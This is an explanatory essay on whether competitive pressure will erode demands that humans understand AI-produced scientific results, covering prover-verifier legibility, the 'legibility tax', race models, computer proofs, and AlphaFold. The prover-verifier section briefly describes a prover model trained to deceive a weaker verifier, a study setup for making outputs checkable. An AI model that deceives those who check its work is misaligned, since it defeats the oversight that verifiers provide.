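# Will Competition Erode the Requirement That Humans Understand AI-Made Science?

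## What it means to require understanding, and how competition bears on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins, propose new materials and prove mathematical theorems. Many of their results come without an explanation that a person can follow. Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts using large amounts of data. Engineers can score a trained network's outputs, but usually nobody can explain how it produced them. Such a network is an opaque predictor. The older ideal in science is the explicit model, an account in equations, mechanisms or argued steps that a person can inspect and reason with.

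A comprehension requirement is a law, a journal or prize rule, or a professional custom under which a result counts only if humans can understand it. Many institutions still hold to something like this. Meeting such a requirement takes time and sometimes reduces accuracy, so competing laboratories, companies and countries have reason to be reluctant to meet it.

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter describes a risk that AI systems will express discoveries in concepts that do not map onto human ones, leaving the discoveries buried in output that no institution can parse. Carter proposes building systems to explain what other systems find, and does not want research to slow down. Whether anyone will wait for those explanations depends partly on what people mean when they ask for them.

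### Four meanings of "comprehensible"

In the weakest sense, a result is comprehensible if someone can check it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this sense precisely for large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. One model, the prover, writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, judges them. The verifier stands in for a human reader who is less able than the machine. Completeness holds if the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness holds if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write, including a prover trained to deceive. In symbols, with v for the verifier's score, π for the honest prover and π′ for any other, v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every problem x, and v(x, π′(x)) = 0 whenever π′(x)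 is wrong. Soundness is much harder to achieve, since a verifier that accepts everything will accept all the honest prover's work. Real models and people only approximate either condition.

An outside check is a test of correctness that needs no understanding of the result, such as a blind trial of a drug or a comparison of yesterday's forecast with today's weather. Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, provide an unusually strict outside check. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and a chain of inferences in the program's language, and the program mechanically checks every step, accepting the proof only if each inference follows by fixed logical rules from what came before. Lean is the most popular proof assistant, according to the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A person still has to read the theorem's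 statement, because the program cannot confirm that the formal definitions capture what mathematicians mean by the words.

People can also use a result that nobody can explain. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years even though its mechanism is still not fully clear. Similarly, chess players improve by studying the moves of engines that no human can beat, even though they still can't understand some of those moves.

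In a stronger sense, a result is comprehensible when someone can say why it holds. This differs from knowing why a machine produced it. A biologist who asks why a drug works wants the first kind of explanation, while a rejected borrower who asks why a machine turned down the application wants the second. Kirchner and colleagues use "explainability" for an account of the machine's own reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was right, and they point out that a solution can be easy to check without such an account. Even a perfectly faithful description of how a network reached its answer may be too complicated to help anyone judge the answer.

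The fullest sense of understanding concerns a community. In June 2026 a working group drawn mostly from mathematics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The group counts understanding and judgment among the products of mathematics, along with results, and argues that mathematicians need this shared expertise to use results well and find new questions worth asking. Digestion is a community's work of explaining, simplifying and absorbing a result after someone has found it. This work has begun once one expert grasps a proof, but it is more clearly done when students can learn the proof in a term.

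A legible result is one that a trained human can follow, explain to a colleague and build on. Kirchner and colleagues use a less demanding definition, calling outputs legible to people if those people accept the correct ones and are not fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. They concede that this does not capture everything a person might want from legibility.

### Opaque methods and opaque results

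A method is opaque when people can't read the procedure but can read its output, whereas a result is opaque when the output itself is unreadable. Much of the philosophical writing on neural networks concerns methods, where the opacity is narrower than the phrase "black box" suggests. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that nothing about training a network is mysterious, and students in a first course often program the procedure themselves. But people cannot survey the trained network. They can inspect its weights, but the weights generally have no intelligible interpretation in terms of the network's subject matter, such as proteins or clouds.

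A method's opacity can matter little, as a case from knot theory shows. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a link between geometric and algebraic measurements of knots but did not know precisely what it was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones. The network reached about 78% accuracy, compared with about 25% for chance, so a link probably existed. They then measured how strongly the network's error responded to each geometric quantity, and three stood out. By hand, they combined those three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured a relation between it and the signature. The mathematicians used the network to decide where to look, but the justification of what they found did not rest on it.

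Duede draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people come upon ideas, and the context of justification, where they defend them. A network's opacity does no harm in discovery, but it becomes a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, as with the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts. Any reasons for believing the output then lie inside the network or in an outside check.

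The clearest example of an opaque result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an Anthropic mathematician released the proof in November 2026 as millions of lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper. Lean accepts every step, but no human can yet follow the argument as a whole. Research into the inner workings of neural networks would not by itself solve this problem, because mathematicians would still have to read the proof even if they had a complete account of how the AI system found it.

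### Who demands understanding, and what they want from it

Regulators mostly care about accountability. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, which lets the applicant correct an error or contest the decision. These must be the lender's actual reasons, so the requirement applies to the method. Medicine is more mixed. Drug regulators rely heavily on clinical trials, and doctors prescribe metformin although its mechanism is not settled. But Duede notes that when a model proposes a diagnosis, a doctor who cannot explain why it chose that diagnosis over another has reason to doubt that acting on it is justified.

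Journal editors want errors caught before publication, and traditional refereeing depends on a reader who can follow the argument. For machine-made results, the Leiden working group suggests that mathematical organisations might go further and require human descriptions of the central arguments, with formal verification where appropriate.

Prize committees want to avoid honouring a mistake or the wrong person. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that offers $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, lists its conditions in the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). A solution must appear in a publication whose referees are experts in the field and verify what they review. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among the world's mathematicians, which the institute may judge by the articles, conferences and awards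 devoted to it. The institute may relax the conditions on publication if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. The word "understanding" does not appear in these rules, but in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) the institute wrote that the principles behind them concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The rules therefore require understanding only indirectly, by assuming that mathematicians accept a proof because they understand it. If mathematicians began to accept proofs because a proof assistant had checked them, the rules as written would not obviously prevent such a proof from winning.

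Professional custom sets the most demanding standard of these sources but has the least power to enforce it. For De Toffoli and Duede, an intelligible proof gives readers grounds for believing its conclusion without relying on anyone's testimony, because in principle they can check it alone. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* adds that a proof should impart an understanding of why its conclusion is true. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, hold that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding. If people want understanding because it catches errors, a better way of catching errors can replace it, but not if they want the understanding itself. An outside check also doesn't give a borrower who was refused a loan any reasons to contest.

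### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the gap between the best performance anyone can reach without the requirement and the best they can reach with it, plus the time and cost of explaining. Both sides of the comparison need to be the best achievable, because comparing a superb opaque predictor with a mediocre explicit model overstates the tax.

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for a loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss in that experiment at 20 percentage points. The model trained to be checkable got 60% of grade-school mathematics problems right, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The wider definition, which also includes time and money, follows the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. Leike was writing about alignment,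 the work of making an AI system do what people intend, and divided its tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it, so a system that must always make two attempts where its rival makes one has a tax of 100%.

A tax of this kind can be negative. Leike mentions alignment training that raised scores on several benchmarks, and a scientist who finds a mistake while writing up an explanation benefits in a similar way. But when the tax is positive, competition makes it hard to accept. Leike thought even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch, and that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain significant taxes unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them.

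Kim and Lee propose a way to shrink the performance part of the tax. They train one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker reader can check them. The solver then doesn't have to sacrifice performance for clarity. If this division of labour carries over to research, most of the tax will be the time and money spent on rewriting, and how much the delay matters will depend on who else is competing.

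### A worked example of a race

Suppose a laboratory has a result today but would need 20 days to explain it. A prize worth 100 goes to whoever publishes first, and one rival working on the same problem is equally likely to finish at any time in the next 100 days. If the laboratory waits until it can explain the result, the rival has a 20% chance of publishing first, so the laboratory's expected gain is 80. Suppose also that publishing without an explanation reduces the laboratory's gain by 15, because others doubt the result or think less of the laboratory. Publishing at once then yields 85, so the laboratory publishes the unexplained result.

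If AI cuts the explaining to 2 days, the expected loss from waiting falls to 2, and the laboratory explains first. But if AI also makes the rival ten times faster, so that it will finish within 10 days, the chance of losing during those 2 days is 2 in 10, and the expected loss is 20 again. The last row of the table shows that many slow rivals have nearly the same effect as one fast rival.

| Situation | Days to explain | Rivals | Average cost of waiting | Choice if opacity costs 15 |
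|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | One, within 100 days | 20 | Release unexplained |
| Faster explaining | 2 | One, within 100 days | 2 | Explain first |
| Faster explaining, faster rival | 2 | One, within 10 days | 20 | Release unexplained |
| Faster explaining, more rivals | 2 | Ten, each within 100 days | about 18 | Release unexplained |

With one rival, the expected loss from waiting is the prize multiplied by the explaining time and divided by the period in which the rival will finish. The laboratory's decision therefore depends on the penalty for opacity and on how long explaining takes relative to the gap between rivals. With these figures, the laboratory explains if doing so takes less than 15% of the rival's period. Better tools for explanation do not protect understanding if they speed up discovery just as much.

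If a rule prevents everyone from claiming the prize without an explanation, and the rival also needs 20 days to write one, the laboratory that finished first will also explain first, so it loses nothing by waiting. This is Leike's point about enforcement in another form. The argument fails if the rival explains much faster, if it works where the rule does not apply, or if colleagues credit whoever announced first regardless of the rule.

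Economists have studied similar races in which researchers trade speed against quality rather than explanation. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have had a breakthrough and must decide how long to let it mature before disclosing it. Improving their ability to discover ideas and improving their ability to develop them have "contrasted effects" on quality, which fits the difference between faster rivals and faster explaining. More efficient researchers in the model always wait longer than their less efficient opponents, so the leader in a race may be the one most able to take the time to explain a result.

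Evidence from real races comes from structural biology, where teams compete to work out the shapes of proteins by experiment. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. They estimated how promising each project had looked beforehand and compared projects at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th. Teams finished the more promising structures over two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Promising proteins may simply be harder, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups with less stake in publishing first, and there the link between promise and poor quality was weaker. In a survey experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be competitive. These findings are about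 careful execution, and even a well-executed structure may be one that nobody can explain. But they do show researchers giving up something they value to save a couple of months, especially on the questions they consider most important.

The worked example is much simpler than any of these races, with a single prize and nothing for the loser. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports from Hill and Stein's research that teams who came second with a protein structure were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and their papers drew 21% fewer citations. If the runner-up loses only about a fifth of the prize, waiting 20 days in the starting case lowers the laboratory's payoff by about 4, and the laboratory explains after all. The race to settle a famous conjecture is probably closer to winner-take-all than the race to solve a typical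 protein structure.

The example also leaves out any later reward for explaining. A real laboratory can publish now, explain the result next year and get credit for both, in which case the race delays understanding but doesn't prevent it. Delay is still costly. Hill and Stein found that later teams recovered most of the quality lost to haste, but usually by running a whole new experiment. They estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

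The penalty of 15 is the most artificial number in the example, because it is simply assumed. In practice, a trusted outside check lowers the penalty, since readers have less reason to doubt an unexplained result that has passed one. The penalty probably also falls as unexplained results become ordinary. A regulator can raise it so high that no lead in the race would make up for it.

### Questions to put to every field

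Fields differ in nearly all of these quantities, and few have measured them. The history of each can still be compared with the others by asking the same things of it:

- Who demanded understanding, and did they want it for its own sake or as a guard against error?
- What did opacity gain, in accuracy, time or money?
- What outside check replaced understanding, and how much of the result did it cover?
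- What did people lose when they went without an explanation?
- Did understanding come later, and if so, who did the work?

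## Results used without understanding before 2018

### Drugs and patents

Medicine has never required an explanation for every drug. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), gives the example of modafinil, which keeps people awake and whose package insert states that its mechanism is unknown. Companies have long found drugs by trial and error, testing new substances on mice and moving the promising ones to human trials. Since 1962 American law has required manufacturers to show through well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not why. In the 1950s doctors were already prescribing metformin, another drug without a settled mechanism.

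Some results are explained long after they come into use. Aspirin dates from 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, though the date depends on what counts as an explanation. The pharmacologist John Vane had already shown in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Patients benefited from aspirin before it was explained, but researchers had to wait for the leads on better painkillers that the explanation gave them.

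A clinical trial can substitute for an explanation because it measures what patients care about, but it covers only the kinds of people who enrolled, and only for as long as the trial lasts. Zittrain points out that harmful interactions between drugs are usually discovered only after the drugs are on sale.

Patent law requires even less. The leading American case is *Diamond Rubber Co. v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Co.* (1911), about a rubber carriage tyre that stayed in its metal channel better than earlier ones. The Supreme Court held that an inventor need not understand the scientific principles behind an invention. The inventor must still describe it clearly enough for others skilled in the trade to make and use it. An inventor with a working device therefore has no legal reason to wait for a theory before filing.

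### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics seems to be the field least able to do without understanding, since a proof is supposed to show its reader why the conclusion must hold. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem tested that idea. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe had published a short, readable proof in 1879, but it contained a fatal mistake that went unnoticed for 11 years. Percy Heawood was eventually able to find the mistake because the proof was readable.

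The successful proof kept Kempe's plan, which supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. A cluster of countries is "reducible" if this smallest map cannot contain it, because anyone who had coloured the rest of the map with four colours could extend the colouring to the cluster, if necessary after swapping some colours. A set of clusters is "unavoidable" if every map contains at least one of them. If every cluster in an unavoidable set is reducible, the smallest five-colour map would have to contain a cluster that it cannot contain, so no such map exists.

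To show that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians give each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k, then move charge between countries according to fixed rules. In the maps that matter for the proof, the total charge is 12 by Euler's formula, and moving charge doesn't change it. Since the total stays positive, at least one country must end up with a positive charge. The mathematicians then show that any such country lies in or near one of the clusters.

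Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed such a set in 1976. Their first version had 1,936 clusters, which they cut to 1,482 for publication, according to *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016). They worked out 487 rules for moving charge and examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to test the clusters. They estimated that a person working full-time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder clusters by hand.

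Appel and Haken hurried to announce their proof of the four color theorem because at least three other mathematicians were close to one, and they thought it too risky to wait another five months. Their children helped with the checking. Laurel Appel went through 700 pages in a month and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors, and the team announced the proof in July. Frank Allaire, one of the rivals they had beaten, then refereed the computer part. More time would have allowed more checking but not a readable proof, because nobody knew how to write one.

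Many mathematicians were disappointed by Appel and Haken's proof. Ian Stewart complained that it did not explain why the theorem was true and made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet the graduate students, reasoning that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, since there was no credit for being second, and a decent proof might never come.

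*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs a different objection, which the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made in 1979. A traditional proof convinces its readers, a person can survey it, and someone could in principle write it out in formal logic. Tymoczko accepted that the four-colour proof was convincing and could be formalized, but nobody could survey the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Belief in the theorem therefore depended partly on evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that this was the first theorem people knew from experience and that the concept of proof would have to change.

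Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a proof that a good mathematician writes but others cannot follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that long calculations by hand also rest on experience, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that the grounds for the four-color theorem are partly empirical, but thought that a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a person's.

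The later history of the proof supports Prawitz on trustworthiness. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through it and gave up after a week. They were most worried about the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand. They wrote their own proof, published in 1997, with 633 clusters and 32 rules, and used a computer for both halves of the checking, which anyone could repeat at home in a few hours. Georges Gonthier later used the proof assistant Coq to check a full proof of the theorem.

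These simplifications mainly made the theorem easier to check. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that it was "not yet fully understood". The newest proof, in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), uses even more cases. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues rely on more than 8,200 clusters and note that no human needs to look at them. But they also learned that reducible clusters turn up almost everywhere in a map, even in "flat" regions where every country has six neighbours. This gives a method for colouring a map of n countries in roughly n log n steps, while the earlier method took roughly n².

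Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, still wants a proof that doesn't use a computer. Mathematicians have now waited 50 years for one. The department head expected first-rate mathematicians to stop looking for a decent proof. They have kept looking, though the department head was right that finding one might take a long time.

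### The Kepler conjecture

The referees of the next famous computer proof could not finish checking it. Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the cannonball pyramid, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. They reduced the problem to one ball and its close neighbours, then used a computer to list every pattern of neighbours that could belong to a counterexample and to eliminate the patterns one by one.

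Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a panel of twelve referees reviewed the proof for years, until they "became exhausted and quit". Full publication took nearly eight years. According to an account quoted in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many specific assertions, found each one essentially correct, and were strongly convinced that the approach was sound, but they could not reliably check every step.

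The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof anyway. Its editors also issued a policy under which referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, but would examine the methods used to guard against error. Competition had little to do with the change. One of the most prestigious journals in mathematics had relaxed a requirement for human understanding because its referees had reached the limit of what they could check.

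Meanwhile, Hales had grown frustrated by the delay and in 2003 announced a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. It finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, and produced roughly half a million lines of code. The core of the main program, HOL Light, is only a few hundred lines long, so a sceptic has to trust only a small amount of software. The team corrected hundreds of small errors. They checked a rewritten proof, and Hales and colleagues do not claim that the check certifies the 1998 version.

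Rewriting the proof also made it somewhat easier to understand. Hales found that, until shortly before the end, improving the mathematics nearly always advanced the project more than translating the existing text would have. In 2007, Christian Marchal found a new way to divide the space around the balls, which made the written argument much shorter but gave the computer more cases to check. It took 16 years from the announcement to become certain of the theorem. The written argument is now easier to follow, but people still rely on the computer to rule out the cases.

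### Thurston on what mathematicians want

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that theorems are only part of this. He thought the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness, and arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared them to newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the list.

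Thurston's most striking evidence comes from his own career and involves no computers. Early on, he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from, and people also wanted theorems of their own to prove. Later, when he was working on three-dimensional spaces, he tried to convey how he thought in notes that he sent to a mailing list, which grew to about 1,200 people. Even then, readers reported spending three weeks of a seminar on a single section.

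This is one man's recollection of one field, and Thurston had a stake in the argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, where they praised his vision but complained that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record. Thurston considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. Gonthier and Hales brought them within reach over the next 20 years. Whether they are irrelevant depends on whether a reader wants certainty or insight. Mathematicians still use Thurston's essay to argue for insight, as Klowden and Tao (2026) do in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*.

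### Prediction as a goal in itself

The challenge was more direct in statistics, where Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that statisticians were too attached to explicit models. Most of them assumed that a simple equation had generated their data, estimated its coefficients and drew conclusions from those. Breiman objected that such conclusions describe the equation, which may represent nature poorly. Several different equations often fit the same data about equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman preferred to treat the process that generated the data as unknown and look for whatever algorithm best predicted new cases.

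In one of Breiman's examples, which used data on 155 hepatitis patients, a standard regression had a 17.4% error rate in predicting survival, compared with 12.3% for a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. Using the readable model therefore added about five percentage points of error, though a better explicit model might have narrowed the gap. Breiman still wanted to understand the data. The forest also indicated which variables were informative, and he thought people would learn more about nature from an accurate opaque predictor than from a readable model that fitted badly.

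In replies printed alongside the article, Bradley Efron thought it looked like an argument against scientific insight and in favour of black boxes, even on a second reading. David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as the effect of a new policy, and that these predictions require some understanding of the underlying process. Cox's objection is harder to answer, because testing an algorithm on held-back cases provides an outside check only for cases that resemble the old ones.

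Breiman assumed that people could get the information out afterwards, but the philosopher Paul Humphreys considered the possibility that they could not. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. More work may end ordinary opacity, but it cannot end essential opacity, at least for humans.

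Humphreys also distinguishes two settings for science. In the "hybrid scenario", which he took to be the present one, people and machines share the work, so the methods and results have to fit human abilities. In the "automated scenario", machines have replaced the people, and that constraint disappears. Humphreys offered the automated scenario as a way to think about what science requires, and gave no date for it.

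### Intellectual debt

By 2019 machine learning had spread these questions well beyond medicine and mathematics. People incur what Zittrain calls "intellectual debt" when they accept answers without trying to find the theories behind them. Like borrowing money, this can be sensible, as when a patient takes a life-saving drug even though nobody knows how it works. Zittrain gives three reasons to worry as the debts add up.

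First, people who don't know how something works cannot easily tell when it will fail. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with very high confidence. This is close to Cox's objection, except that here someone chooses the unusual case on purpose.

Unexplained systems also interact. Zittrain's example is a second-hand biology book that two sellers on Amazon priced automatically. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059% of the first's. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Both rules were simple, but it still took a curious biologist to work out what had happened. This would be much harder with opaque predictors. The number of possible interactions also grows faster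 than the number of systems, since 10 systems form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

Zittrain considers the third problem the most profound. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that lack a theory. If they keep the answers and the tools private, the academics who would most like to supply the theory never see what needs explaining. Funders who reward answers can also draw academics away from developing theories.

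As a remedy, Zittrain suggests a public balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers, backed by deposits of the data and algorithms involved. Mathematicians had the equivalent for the four-colour and Kepler proofs without setting anything up. Everyone knew which theorems lacked a satisfying explanation, and anyone looking for one could start from the published work.

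## Protein structure and new materials, 2018 to 2026

The unexplained drugs and theorems of the twentieth century arrived one at a time. After 2018, opaque AI models began to produce unexplained results by the hundred thousand in two fields. Structural biologists use the models to predict the shapes of proteins, and materials scientists use them to predict which crystals can exist. The biologists accepted the predictions with little argument, but the materials scientists still disagree about how many of the predicted crystals are real, new or useful.

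### A blind contest for protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021, experimenters had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. That year, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind.

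The field did have an explicit model. Physicists know the forces between atoms well enough to simulate a folding chain in principle, but the simulations needed far too much computing, even for moderate-sized proteins, and their approximations were too crude. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to use statistics from evolution instead. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. Biologists can therefore compare related proteins from many species to find which parts of the chain lie close together, without calculating any forces. So AlphaFold did not displace an explicit model that worked.

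The field also had a trusted outside check in CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet released, and give teams only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The main score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a prediction fits the true shape. Assessors lay one over the other and calculate the percentage of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% scores 77.5. Assessors can score a method this way without understanding how it works, and teams can't tune their methods to the answers because the answers are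 unpublished.

DeepMind first entered in 2018. On the hardest proteins, which barely resemble any known structure, AlphaFold raised accuracy by more than 20%, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*. By DeepMind's count, it produced good structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next best team managed 14.

AlphaFold 2, a complete redesign, won by far more in 2020. Its median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* puts AlphaFold 2's average GDT_TS at about 88 out of 100. In the contest's overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 had a total of 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

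*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* attributes the wide adoption of protein structure predictors to extensive testing, first in CASP and then in many laboratories' own work. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, although nobody could explain how their network arrives at any particular prediction.

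### How AlphaFold 2 turns sequences into a shape

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for proteins related to the target. It lines their sequences up in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions, which stores what the network has computed about how the two relate.

The network then passes both tables through 48 blocks of calculation, in which each table updates the other. Correlated changes in the sequences suggest which positions are close together, and the pair table in turn affects how the network processes the sequences. Some of the updates work on triangles formed by three positions, A, B and C. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined, so the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.

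The next stage places the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and shifts and rotates them until they form a shape. The whole network then runs several more times on its own output. Finally, a small network gives each amino acid a confidence value from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately AlphaFold placed it.

The confidence values partly make up for the missing explanation, because they show biologists which parts of a predicted structure to doubt. Jumper and colleagues compared the values with the true accuracy for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. As a rule of thumb, a value above 70 means the backbone is probably right, and one above 90 means the prediction should agree closely with experiment.

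DeepMind's engineers designed and published every operation in the network, but researchers still cannot interpret its trained weights. The team examined intermediate predictions to see how the shape develops. For one protein, the right shape appeared early, but for Orf8, a protein from the coronavirus, the predicted shape changed several times and settled only near the end. Other researchers have since tried to extract biological knowledge from such networks.

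### Whether the predictors have learned physics

Jumper and colleagues say they have addressed the "structure prediction component" of the protein folding problem, meaning the final shape. How the chain folds into that shape, and in what order its parts form, is a separate question. AlphaFold's intermediate steps don't show this process, because the network starts with all the amino acids in the same place and often breaks the chain while arranging them. A conventional physics program then corrects impossible bonds, but this doesn't improve the prediction's accuracy on the standard measures.

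A network could still have learned something about the forces without being able to show the folding. Whether it has matters most for drug design, which depends on how a protein holds another molecule. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the two together, which researchers call co-folding. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the drug-like molecule correctly 93% of the time when given the binding site, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program. This gap of 33 percentage points probably overstates the true legibility tax, because Vina is a fast approximation and far from the best physics-based methods. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* also mentions persistent concerns about the models' training data.

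Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) looked for physics more directly in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They took CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in a pocket of the enzyme hold it in place. The team altered the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in three different ways:

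- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, a bulky, oily amino acid that fills the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid as unlike it as possible in size and polarity.

They then gave the altered sequences to four models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four left the ATP where it had been. With phenylalanine, two kept it entirely inside the filled pocket, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The other two moved the ATP, but their predictions were still biased towards the old site. The dissimilar amino acids made little difference to where the models put the ATP.

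CDK2 had been in the training data, so the models might have memorized it. The team repeated the test on MEK1, another enzyme, using a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three models again gave nearly the same answer whatever the alteration, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein. The team then tried AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with bound molecules. In more than half of the cases it had originally got right, it still put the molecule in the same place after the team altered the pocket. Even among predictions with a confidence above 80, 42% to 52% kept the original position, depending on the alteration, compared with 78% when the protein was unaltered.

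These tests assume that the molecule really would leave, so the team checked this with physics simulations. ATP stayed bound with a probability of 0.61 in the normal enzyme, 0.42 in the glycine version and 0.00 in the other two. The glycine result is weak evidence against the models because real ATP might well have stayed, but the other two results are much stronger evidence.

The models did respond to some changes. When the team added methyl groups to a sugar, which should weaken its binding to an enzyme, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the binding pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, even though the simulation still gave a 0.81 probability that the sugar was bound.

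Masters and colleagues suggest that the models failed because changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which related proteins a database search finds, so the models received almost the same information as before. CASP would rarely expose this weakness, because most of its targets are natural proteins, whose relatives are a good guide to their structures. Drug designers often face the unfamiliar conditions that the statistician David Cox warned about, because tumours and viruses can become resistant by altering the pocket where a drug binds.

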